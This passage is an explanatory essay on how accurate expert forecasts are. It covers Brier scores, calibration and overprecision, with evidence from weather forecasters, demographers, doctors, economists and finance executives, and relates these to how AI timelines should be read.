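# How accurate expert forecasts are in hard-to-predict fields, and what that implies for AI timelines

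## What makes a forecast accurate, and what makes a field hard to predict?

Researchers have scored some of the public predictions of economists, political analysts and technologists, and found them less accurate than those of weather forecasters or demographers. Predictions of when artificial intelligence will match human abilities are also judgments about technology, money and politics years ahead. Does the poor record of such judgments justify trusting AI predictions less or moving them later, or only widening their error bars?

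### How to read an AI timeline

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some defined milestone. In conversation, people reduce it to one number, such as "two years". *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, suggests that most of them probably mean the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has reached the milestone. The average date doesn't work for anyone who thinks AI might never reach it, because any chance of "never" makes the average infinite.

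*Broad Timelines* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord and published by Forethought, reproduces the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates. Kokotajlo's milestone is AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Adding up his probabilities year by year gives a median of 2030, when the total passes 50%, and an 80% interval from 2027, when it passes 10%, to some time after 2050, when it passes 90%. The interval is very lopsided, extending three years before the median and more than twenty after it. The most likely single year is 2028, but it is a poor summary of the forecast because Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that the milestone arrives by then. Someone who remembered the forecast as "2028" would wrongly count it as a miss if that year passed without the milestone.

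### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A single probability is hard to check, as meteorologists note in the World Meteorological Organization's online guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*. If someone gives rain a 70% chance, a dry day doesn't prove them wrong. Researchers therefore collect many forecasts and look at two separate properties.

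Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The usual test is to take all the cases in which the forecast was about 80% and check whether the event happened in about 80% of them (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*). Discrimination is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not.

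A perfectly calibrated forecaster can be less informative than an overconfident one. Suppose Anna and Ben answer the same ten yes/no questions, and five of the ten events happen. Anna says 50% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, because half of the events happened, but her forecasts don't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. Ben says 100% to five questions and 0% to the other five, and he is wrong once in each group. He is overconfident, because only 80% of the events he called certain happened, and so did 20% of those he ruled out. But he clearly knows something about these questions, since he got eight of the ten right.

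The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the standard way to combine both properties into one number. In its common yes/no form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Anna's gaps are all 0.5, so her score is 0.25, the same as for anyone who always says 50%. Ben has eight gaps of 0 and two gaps of 1, so his score is 0.20, which is better than Anna's.

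Dimitriadis and colleagues set out how such a score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

For questions like these, miscalibration is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and how often the event happened. For Ben, this is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 in one group and the same in the other. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency, which for Ben is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers them.

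| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben (100% or 0%) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Ben, relabelled (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The last row shows what Ben would have scored if he had said 80% and 20% instead. Foster and Hart (2022) study this correction in *Calibeating*. Replacing each stated probability with the frequency at which such forecasts came true improves the score by exactly the miscalibration. Nothing similar would help Anna, who has all her questions in one group and doesn't know how to divide it. For this reason, Foster and Hart argue that calibration alone is a bad test of expertise. They cite a 1998 proof that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather, by following a mechanical procedure that uses no knowledge of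 weather.

Ben's lead over Anna is small, though. With one more wrong answer, he would score 0.30 and lose to her. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives the general condition that a forecast is useful only if its discrimination is larger than its miscalibration. Overconfidence alone can therefore make a knowledgeable expert score worse than someone who admits to knowing nothing.

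Published Brier scores use two different scales, which often causes confusion. The original formula, from Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly double those above. Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) uses this scale when it calculates that a forecaster who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, which is equivalent to the relabelled Ben's 0.16.

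### Why a score needs a baseline

Brier illustrated his formula with ten real forecasts of rain, which scored 0.19 on his scale, where lower is better. Whether that is a good score depends on how hard the ten days were to predict. It rained on three of them, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another could at best have said 30% each time, and would have scored 0.42. The real forecasts look respectable by comparison.

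A mechanical forecast of this kind is a simple baseline. Meteorologists mostly use two, "no change from the latest observation" and "the long-run average". In economics and politics, "the trend continues" is also a natural choice. The WMO guide uses the word "skill" only for improvement over such a baseline, because a forecast may be accurate only because the weather was easy to predict. Raw scores can be very misleading for rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, a person who always forecasts 1% gets a yes/no Brier score of about 0.01, twenty times better than Ben's, without any insight. For the same reason, comparing raw Brier scores between two fields is nearly useless.

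The choice of baseline can also determine whether experts look accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting and checking experts' political and economic predictions. He offered them three possible outcomes per question, then compared their answers with equal odds on all three and with simple rules that extended the recent past. In *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, Collins argues that extrapolation is the fair standard. Equal odds owe part of their accuracy to whoever wrote the questions, because that person had already left out the absurd answers.

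### Forecasts of numbers and dates

Growth rates, populations and arrival dates are quantities, and they need a few more terms.

Bias is error that leans one way on average. Ten temperature forecasts in the WMO guide were on average 0.8 degrees too warm, while the typical miss in either direction was 2.8 degrees. The bias was smaller because most of the errors cancelled. Anyone who knows about a steady bias can correct it by moving the next forecast the other way, but this doesn't work for errors that scatter in both directions.

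Bias in date forecasts is harder to measure than it looks, because a forecast's error can't be calculated until the event happens. A researcher who scores only the milestones already reached will overestimate how often forecasts are too late, because the sample leaves out predictions whose date has passed without the event happening. A fair check has to count those predictions too.

Coverage measures the calibration of interval forecasts. It is the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. A forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the true value about 80% of the time. If they contain it less often, they are too narrow, an error called overprecision. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overprecision from overrating one's own performance and from thinking oneself better than other people, and they report that it is the most persistent of the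 three. In the studies they cite, people mostly estimated facts like the length of the Nile, and their 90% intervals contained the right answer less than half the time.

Coverage has the same weakness as calibration. An interval from next week to the year 3000 will contain the arrival date of almost any invention, but it is too wide to help anyone plan, so the width of the intervals matters as well. Small samples also make coverage hard to judge. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 80% intervals will, by chance, capture six or fewer of the true values about one time in eight. Distinguishing overprecision from bad luck takes dozens of resolved forecasts that are reasonably independent of each other. If thirty forecasts all fail because of one financial crisis, they should count as closer to one failure than to thirty.

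### Two senses of "chaotic"

A forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and the event it predicts. Errors usually grow with the horizon, at a rate that depends on the subject. Kokotajlo remarks that information about the weather is useful for days, while information about the climate is useful for decades. People tend to call a field chaotic when errors grow quickly, but they can mean two quite different things by the word.

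In the strict sense, a system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow until prediction fails, even though fixed laws govern every step. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz saw this when he restarted a computer model of the weather from rounded numbers and got different weather. Because the errors grow roughly exponentially, even large gains in measurement precision extend a forecast only modestly. If the error doubles every day and the forecast is useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast lasts about ten days. Instruments a thousand times as precise would add about ten more.

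Chaos of this kind doesn't necessarily make a field's forecasters bad. That depends on how fast small errors grow compared with how far ahead people want to predict. Mathematicians express this speed as the Lyapunov time, the time it takes for the gap between two nearby paths to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The Solar System is also chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is several million years, so astronomers can tabulate the planets' positions centuries ahead. Weather follows unchanging laws and forecasters can test their predictions every day, so they can learn how quickly their accuracy falls as they predict further ahead.

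Economies and politics are "chaotic" in a looser sense. They may contain some strict chaos, but people usually consider them hard to predict for other reasons. The textbook chapter *Why does forecasting fail?* uses the statistician Rob Hyndman's checklist of what makes something predictable: how well forecasters understand the causes, how much data they have, whether the forecast itself affects the outcome, whether the future resembles the past, and how much variation is unexplained. Social subjects tend to do badly on most of these criteria.

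The oldest objection is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with authority would change what people do and so make itself wrong. A warning of heavy traffic does this when it sends drivers elsewhere. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts Morgenstern's argument and notes that a forecast can also make itself true, as a platform's guess about what a user will like can. Herbert Simon and other later scholars replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for people's reactions. If announcing a 60-minute delay diverts enough drivers to cut it to 40 minutes, and announcing a 40-minute delay diverts so few that it becomes 60, then some figure in between should come true when announced. In practice, the forecaster also has to predict how people will react.

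A field is also harder to predict when its rules change. The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that people adjust their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships measured under the old policy may fail under the new one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) attributes this problem and Morgenstern's worry to the same cause. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* explains that uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon because ordinary variation accumulates and the process that produces the data may change in the meantime. Wars and epidemics can also disrupt an economy for reasons outside any economic model. Forecasting is harder still when there are few similar cases to learn from. Someone studying the collapse of superpowers has only a handful of examples, none much like the others.

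Most of these problems also apply to forecasting AI timelines. The companies, investors and governments that read the forecasts also decide how much to spend on AI and what to permit.

### What the field limits and what the forecaster can know

Boylan (2015), in *Toward a more precise definition of forecastability*, proposes defining forecastability as the range of errors that forecasters can achieve on average in the long run, and warns against confusing it with stability. For example, tide tables are excellent even though tides rise and fall by metres, while a currency peg can look steady until shortly before it breaks.

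Forecastability in this sense limits discrimination, the ability to tell which events will happen, but not calibration, which depends on whether forecasters know how little they know. For example, no one can forecast tomorrow's lottery numbers, which *What can be forecast?* uses as a stock example of the unpredictable, but anyone who has read the rules can give perfectly calibrated odds for every ticket. So the difficulty of a field is a good excuse for poor discrimination, but not for intervals that are too narrow.

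The separation is less clear outside lotteries, because forecasters learn how little they know mostly from feedback. Even the mechanical procedures that guarantee calibration need a long series of forecasts, with each outcome revealed along the way. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, so a forecaster whose interval for the date was too narrow can't use the outcome to make a better forecast of the same event. Evidence about the calibration of AI timelines has to come from other forecasts, by the same people or by people in similar fields.

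A known bias in that evidence would be a reason to move a timeline earlier or later. Weak discrimination would be a reason to rely more on another estimate, and overprecision would be a reason to spread the probability over more years. A field can be hard to predict without its forecast dates being too early or too late.

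## How accurate are experts in stable fields or fields with fast feedback?

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and demographers study populations that change slowly. Their records show how accurate experts can be under favourable conditions. Doctors who estimate how long a dying patient will live also deal with a fairly regular process, but their predictions are much less accurate.

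### Rain and temperature

The US National Weather Service has issued probabilities of rain nationwide since 1965, so its forecasters had years of daily practice by the time researchers tested them. In *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) followed 14 forecasters in St. Louis through one winter. On 257 occasions, the forecasters gave probabilities of rain or snow for each of the next three twelve-hour periods, and Winkler and Murphy compared these with readings from twenty gauges around the city. The average probability for a typical spot was about 23%, and the typical gauge recorded rain or snow in 23% of the periods. Forecasts also matched outcomes closely at most levels of probability. If anything, the forecasters were a little underconfident, as rain came slightly less often than they expected when they gave it a low probability and slightly more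 often when they gave it a high one.

The same forecasters did badly on a question they didn't normally answer, the chance of rain at one or more of the twenty gauges. This can't be lower than the chance at any single gauge, and it should often be higher, because a shower can miss one gauge and hit another. But in 689 of 771 cases the forecasters gave the same number as their highest forecast for any single gauge, and in 59 cases they gave a lower one. Their average forecast was 24%, while rain fell somewhere in the area 33% of the time. Lack of practice is the natural explanation. Confusion may have contributed, since an earlier survey had found that many Weather Service forecasters disagreed about what a "probability of rain" meant, but Winkler and Murphy had printed the definitions on every response sheet.

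*The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1975) describes experiments in which nine forecasters in Denver and Milwaukee gave ranges for future temperatures. Their ranges were generally better than ranges based only on past temperatures. Two of the Denver forecasters chose ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the next high or low. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the true temperature 45% of the time, and the 75% ranges contained it 73% of the time. These ranges were less than half as wide as the ones based on past temperatures.

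Even these forecasters seem to have made their ranges too narrow when forecasting further ahead. Their ranges for 24 hours ahead contained the truth only 39% and 67% of the time, and were barely wider than their ranges for 12 hours ahead. This evidence is weak, as it comes from 66 forecasts. Two other Denver forecasters started from a range of fixed width and stated the probability that the temperature would fall inside it. They were clearly overconfident. They gave five-degree ranges an average probability of 60%, but the temperature fell inside those ranges 46% of the time. With two people in each group, it's hard to tell whether the difference came from how the question was asked or from the forecasters.

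Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the experiments of the time and found good calibration among weather forecasters and overconfidence almost everywhere else. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, also found weather forecasters well calibrated. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, when people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time, the ranges missed it 20% to 50% of the time. They suspected that weather forecasters did better because they practised with probabilities daily, but thought that nobody had yet established this.

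Three decades later, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) ran a much larger check in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, using almost 13 million rain probabilities for 734 US weather stations over two years. They measured skill as the percentage by which a forecaster's Brier score was lower than the score from always forecasting the average frequency of rain, which was about 22% for a twelve-hour period. For example, the Weather Service's one-day forecasts in the cooler half of the year scored 0.090, which was 47% lower than the baseline of 0.170.

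| Days ahead (October to March) | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 42% |
| 2 | 41% | 37% |
| 3 | 33% | 27% |
| 6 | not in the study | 12% |
| 7 | not in the study | 6% |
| 9 | not in the study | −8% |

Skill fell over the first six days almost entirely because discrimination got worse. Calibration hardly changed with the forecast horizon, and Bickel and colleagues see no reason why it should, because a forecaster who knows less can give less extreme probabilities.

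The Weather Service wasn't perfectly calibrated. In the warmer months, its three-day forecasts gave an average 16% chance of rain, but it rained 22% of the time. The data may explain some of that gap, because the Service's website didn't display a 0% chance of rain and rarely displayed 10%, and Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as zero. Most of the Service's probabilities also failed a strict statistical test of calibration. But with so many forecasts, the test detects even small errors, and it treats forecasts for neighbouring towns as independent even though the same storm can hit both.

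The negative number in the table reflects a real failure of calibration. Forecasters at The Weather Channel adjusted the predictions for the first six days, but the company published its computer's output for days seven to nine unadjusted. In the warmer months, its probabilities of rain for days eight and nine were more extreme than those for the next day. Customers would have been better off with the average frequency of rain. This supports discounting, which here means giving the forecast less weight and the long-run average more as the horizon grows.

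### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Bauer et al. (2015) estimate that weather forecasts three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of useful range per decade, so a six-day forecast became as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. When European governments set up a joint forecasting centre in 1976, skilful ten-day forecasts were "little more than a dream", according to WMO's *Weather and Climate Forecasting*. The centre achieved them in February 2010.

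Chaos, meaning extreme sensitivity to starting conditions, will eventually stop this progress. The meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues looked for the limit in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). For part of the study, they ran a detailed global model twice from almost identical starting conditions, treated one run as the real weather and checked how long the other stayed close to it. Small disturbances that no one can measure, such as those in developing thunderstorms, grow until they alter whole weather systems. According to Penn State, Zhang put the limit at about two weeks on average, compared with nine or ten days for reliable forecasts at the time.

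Other meteorologists questioned the method. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) describes the original result as a best case, in which a nearly perfect model with starting errors a tenth of today's size would extend the forecast by at most five days.

Forecasters deal with this sensitivity by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions, all consistent with the measurements. This set of runs is called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain in Chicago on Friday, the raw probability of rain is 30%. The runs usually give similar forecasts for tomorrow, but they diverge further ahead and eventually are no more alike than random days from the same season. The ensemble therefore gives forecasters an estimate of their uncertainty, which varies from day to day with the state of the atmosphere.

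Raw ensemble forecasts are often off-centre and too narrow. To correct them, meteorologists can rerun a current model on years of past weather and compare the results with what happened. They shift the forecasts down if the model was consistently too warm, and widen them if the actual weather fell outside the ensemble too often. They can estimate how much to shift and widen because they have so many past errors to learn from.

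The St. Louis forecasters achieved their calibration before weather services adopted ensembles in the 1990s, apparently through years of comparing forecasts with outcomes. Forecasts of a strictly chaotic system can therefore be well calibrated, as long as forecasters predict only the average beyond the limit of predictability.

### Population projections

Population is easier to forecast over short horizons, because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years are alive today. A US National Research Council panel checked the United Nations' world population projections in *Beyond Six Billion* (2000). Almost all of the projections for the year 2000, going back to one from 1957, were within about 4% of the figure the panel used. The worst, from 1968, was about 7% too high.

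The UN's projection of world population in 2000 was impressively accurate for a forecast made decades ahead, although a simple baseline also does fairly well. World population was about 3.5 billion in 1968 and growing about 2% a year. Extending that rate to 2000 gives roughly 6.7 billion. The UN projected about 6.5 billion, and the true figure was a little over 6 billion. The demographers did better than the trend line because they expected growth to slow, but they underestimated how much it would.

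Errors for single countries were larger. The panel found that they averaged about 5% five years ahead and 17% thirty years ahead, and that many cancelled out in the world total. The most damaging errors came when birth rates changed direction. Demographers before the Second World War generally didn't foresee the baby boom, and those working during the boom didn't foresee how quickly it would end. The UN repeatedly projected that South Korea's birth rate would recover, but it fell to about 0.7 children per woman in 2023. Such errors tend to persist for years and to affect several countries at once.

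The UN's probability intervals have a much shorter record than its central projections. For decades it published "high" and "low" variants, which assumed half a child more or less per woman but had no stated probability, so nobody can calculate their coverage. *World population stabilization unlikely this century* (2014), by Patrick Gerland of the UN and colleagues, gave an 80% interval of 9.6 to 12.3 billion for 2100, around a central figure of 10.9 billion. By 2024, the UN had lowered its central figure to 10.2 billion, which is still inside the interval but more than halfway to its lower bound. It is too early to call the interval too narrow, because 2100 is more than seventy years away and later revisions could raise the figure again.

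### Doctors' estimates of survival

Terminal illness is a fairly regular process, and every prediction of how long a patient will live can eventually be checked. For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000), Christakis and Lamont telephoned doctors in Chicago who had just referred a patient to hospice care, asked how long the patient had to live, and later recorded the date of death. The analysis covers 343 doctors and 468 patients. Half of the patients died within 24 days.

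Christakis and Lamont counted an estimate as accurate if the patient lived between two-thirds and four-thirds of the predicted time. By that standard, 20% of the estimates were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. On average, the predicted survival was 5.3 times the actual survival. Patients who died within a month account for much of this average, because a small error in days makes a large ratio when someone lives only a few days. But the estimates were also too optimistic when the error is measured in time instead of as a ratio, since 46% of patients died at least a month before the predicted date and only 13% at least a month after it.

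The doctors were also poor at distinguishing patients who would live longer from those who would die sooner. The correlation between predicted and actual survival was 0.28, so the predictions accounted for about 8% of the variation among patients. A reader of such estimates would have reason both to shift them towards shorter survival and to move them closer to the typical survival of hospice patients, because the first adjustment alone would leave most of the error in place.

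Poor feedback is a plausible cause. In the previous year, the typical doctor had referred eight patients to a hospice, where other people often take over the care. A weather forecaster can get feedback on that many forecasts in a week. Few doctors write down a predicted date and check it later. The study only partly supports this explanation. Doctors in the most experienced quarter were more accurate, but those who had recently seen more similar patients or made more hospice referrals were not. Doctors who had known the patient longer made more errors. Christakis and Lamont suggest that personal investment in the outcome may distort the estimate, and more feedback might not correct that.

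The form of the question may matter too. The doctors in Chicago gave a single best guess, so their answers can show bias but not, directly, whether their probabilities were calibrated. In a US study called SUPPORT, doctors instead gave the probability that a seriously ill patient would survive two months and six months. A commentary on CancerNetwork reports that these estimates were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than a statistical model's, with no evident lean towards optimism. Comparison with a model is weaker evidence than comparison with actual deaths, but the result is a reason not to assume that all medical forecasts are five times too optimistic.

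### When does experience make a forecaster trustworthy?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of expertise. Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for either condition, because people can feel sure of patterns that don't exist.

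A regular environment in this sense can still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker, where a good player often loses a hand but can learn the odds. Weather is similar. Population has strong regularities, but a demographer who makes thirty-year projections will see the outcomes of only a few during a career. The conditions apply specifically to intuition, and a demographer with a good statistical model can do better than intuition would allow.

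Koehler, Brenner and Griffin compared published calibration results from several professions in *The Calibration of Expert Judgment* (2002). Weather forecasters were the best calibrated, and results in fields such as medicine, law and business were generally worse. The people and the questions differed between fields, so the comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from the difficulty of the task.

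More usefully, it found that the experts tended to judge how well a case fitted an outcome, and to neglect how common that outcome was and how reliable their evidence was. As a result, they overestimated the probability of rare outcomes and underestimated that of common ones. In one well-known study of patients with a cough, doctors gave some patients a nearly 90% chance of having pneumonia, but only about one in five of them had it. The doctors needed to give more weight to how rarely a cough means pneumonia, since wider error bars wouldn't fix a mistake like this.

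AI timelines only partly meet Kahneman and Klein's first condition. Some inputs to AI progress, such as computing power, have followed fairly regular trends, but there are no past cases of those trends leading to human-level AI. The second condition is even harder to meet. Forecasters can practise on questions that resolve within a year, such as benchmark scores, but the St. Louis forecasters' trouble with an unfamiliar question about familiar weather suggests that calibration on those questions may not carry over to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Both shortfalls are reasons to consider giving a timeline less weight or widening its range, but not to move it earlier or later.

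## How accurate are economic forecasts?

Economists get regular feedback, because governments publish growth and inflation figures at least every quarter. But economies can change direction suddenly, and forecasters have few past examples of each kind of turn to learn from. Their predictions are useful for the next few months but much weaker a year or two ahead, when forecasters also tend to be overconfident.

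### Recessions

*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts of annual growth with the outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The forecasts were the consensus, which is the average forecast of private economists, and those of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The paper defined a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or about 12%.

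In April of the year before, the consensus forecast was for growth in 148 of the 153 recession years, and the IMF expected growth in 147. The table shows how the consensus changed as the year approached. The two middle columns count missed recessions and false alarms, and the fourth counts all the years in which the consensus correctly forecast whether the economy would grow or shrink.

| Date of forecast | Recessions missed (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153) | Right side of zero (of 1,306) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years |
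|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, year before | 148 | 8 | 1,150 | 5.9 points |
| October, year before | 139 | 18 | 1,149 | 4.8 points |
| April, same year | 69 | 27 | 1,210 | 2.0 points |
| October, same year | 35 | 33 | 1,238 | 0.4 points |

Someone who never predicted a recession would have been right 1,153 times, slightly more often than the economists' consensus was on either date in the year before. The consensus beat this baseline only once the forecast year had started.

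A forecast of growth doesn't rule out a recession, so this count is less damning than it sounds. Suppose an economist sees a 70% chance that output will grow by 3% and a 30% chance that it will shrink by 3%. The average is growth of 1.2%, so the economist could honestly forecast growth while thinking a recession more than twice as likely as usual. The count therefore shows that economists were poor at telling recession years from other years a year ahead. It can't show whether they were overconfident, because they gave no probabilities. Their forecasts for recession years started to fall below their usual level around the middle of the year before, so they did have some inkling of trouble.

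Most of the large apparent bias towards optimism in the last column of the table comes from selecting years that turned out badly. Forecasts for those years will nearly always be too high, just as forecasts for boom years will nearly always be too low. Across all years, the average forecast began at about 3% for advanced economies and 4.5% for emerging ones, then drifted down over the next 24 months. That suggests some optimism, but much less than 5.9 points.

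The 153 recessions are also not all independent tests, because 40 of them happened in 2009, in the same global crisis. But the record before that crisis was no better. The April forecasts missed all 70 earlier recessions.

Even in the spring of the year in which downturns occurred, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of them, according to a review of its forecasts since 1988 by an economist named Brigden (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). An and colleagues found that it had predicted about half by then. The choice of countries may explain the difference, since Brigden's list included places as small as Nauru.

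Given this record, someone estimating the chance of a recession next year should rely mostly on the long-run frequency of about 12% and give little weight to the growth forecast until the year is close.

### Why do economists miss recessions?

Recessions are rare, and some follow shocks that nobody could reasonably foresee. An and colleagues tested part of this explanation by leaving out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis. Forecasts for the remaining recessions were about as bad, so surprise crises of those kinds can't be the main reason forecasts are bad.

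Another explanation is that forecasters revise too slowly. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that "we break the good or bad news to ourselves slowly". If economists used all the news at once, their last revision wouldn't help predict their next one. But in An and colleagues' data, revisions tended to continue in the same direction. When the consensus forecast for a country had fallen by one point between October and April, it fell by another 0.35 points on average by the following October. The IMF's forecasts showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In recession years, however, forecasters revised much faster, and An and colleagues found no clear sign of the pattern. Slow revision may delay the first warnings, but it probably doesn't explain why forecasts were still too high in the middle of a recession.

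Herding, where forecasters stay close to each other for safety, is a popular explanation with mixed support. The errors of the consensus and the IMF had a correlation above 0.9, which would result from herding, but also from forecasters reading the same statistics. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) summarises research on US forecasters in which individuals typically overreacted to news while their average forecast underreacted. Both can happen if economists receive different pieces of news, because each piece then moves only some of the forecasts. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, attribute the biases to too much faith in private information, which is nearly the opposite of copying others. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, describe work suggesting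 that some forecasters have incentives to make more extreme forecasts than accuracy alone would justify.

Economists may also avoid predicting recessions because a false alarm could hurt their standing more than missing a recession along with everyone else. The forecasts made in April of the year before fit this explanation, with 148 missed recessions and only 8 false alarms. But forecasters also missed booms, where this fear shouldn't apply. Even in December of a boom year, the average forecast was about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that economists lack information more than incentives, although they don't claim to have settled the question. Forecasters who know little about the coming year will predict something close to a normal one, and will therefore miss both recessions and booms.

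### How sure are professional forecasters?

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters can reveal overprecision because it collects probabilities as well as single-number forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs the survey, which began in 1968. Each quarter, economists divide 100% probability among ranges of values for variables such as growth and inflation. For example, an economist might give a 40% chance that inflation will be between 2.5% and 2.9%, and spread the other 60% over higher and lower ranges.

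The psychologist Don Moore and Sandy Campbell analysed 16,559 of these forecasts. The Irish Times (2024) reported that the economists were on average 53% confident but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Economists who found the ranges too narrow could have put less probability on each, so narrow ranges don't excuse the gap between confidence and accuracy.

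Moore and Campbell found that forecasters were too sure of the accuracy of their forecasts but showed little bias. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024) summarises their study as finding little evidence of optimism. To avoid being misled by chance patterns, Moore and Campbell split the data in half and gave priority to results that appeared in both halves. More experienced forecasters were right more often, but they were also more confident, so experience didn't solve the problem of overconfidence.

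The overall figures don't show how much the results depend on the forecast horizon. *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a Liberty Street Economics post by the New York Fed economist Marco Del Negro, covers the same survey from 1982 to 2022. Del Negro and two co-authors estimated each economist's uncertainty from the stated probabilities, then compared it with the errors that followed. If the economists were right about their own accuracy, the ratio of squared errors to stated variance would average one.

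For forecasts made one to two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four for both growth and inflation. Because the ratio uses squares, typical errors were roughly 1.4 to 2 times as large as the economists expected. For forecasts made in the last few quarters before the outcome, the ratio was below one, so the economists were, if anything, too cautious. By then they had seen much of the data for the year they were predicting.

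This result partly conflicts with Moore and Campbell's, perhaps partly because the methods differ. Moore and Campbell counted how often economists picked the right range, while Del Negro and co-authors fitted a smooth curve to each set of answers, and they warn that the choice of curve greatly affects the results at long horizons. The estimates for long horizons are also imprecise. The overconfidence is statistically clear for growth forecasts more than six quarters ahead, but it could be due to chance for inflation forecasts.

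### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, found a larger gap between confidence and accuracy among US finance executives. They surveyed executives every quarter from 2001 to 2011 and collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The executives gave their expected return over the next year, a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The range between the low and high figures was therefore an 80% interval, but it contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters, it did so only 59% of the time.

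The executives' intervals were far too narrow compared with past returns. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past annual returns covered 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the answers were wider than that. The executives could have done much better by looking up the historical spread. The widths don't depend on what the market did next, whereas the share of intervals that contained the actual return could exaggerate the problem on its own, because hundreds of executives in the same survey were predicting the same return. In the first survey of 2008, for example, none of the 280 executives gave an interval that contained the next year's return.

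Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, extended the surveys to 2017. Actual returns fell within the forecast intervals 31.5% of the time over the whole period, and only 24% of the time in the surveys added after mid-2011. The average forecast return was 5.0%, the same as the average actual return, so fixing the intervals would have required widening them rather than shifting every forecast up or down.

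The evidence for overprecision is stronger than the evidence for "no bias", because the overprecision is large enough to be clear even though the surveys cover only about seventeen years. Annual returns typically differed from their average by about 17 points, so a bias of several points could easily go unnoticed over that period.

Boutros and colleagues also checked whether the executives learned from their mistakes. After a miss, the executives widened their next interval by about 2 points, from a starting width of roughly 12. They widened it by 3 points after their first miss, but had stopped widening by the ninth. The executives with the narrowest expectations for the market also learned the least. Boutros and colleagues show that someone who updates sensibly but starts out much too sure would behave this way, because strong beliefs need a lot of evidence to change.

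The executives surveyed were not market forecasters, and usually only 5% to 8% of those invited answered. But Ben-David and colleagues found that the executives were similarly overprecise about the returns on their own companies' projects, which they should know well. The executives' ranges for ten-year stock market returns were also too narrow, though less so.

### Simple baselines and the years since 2020

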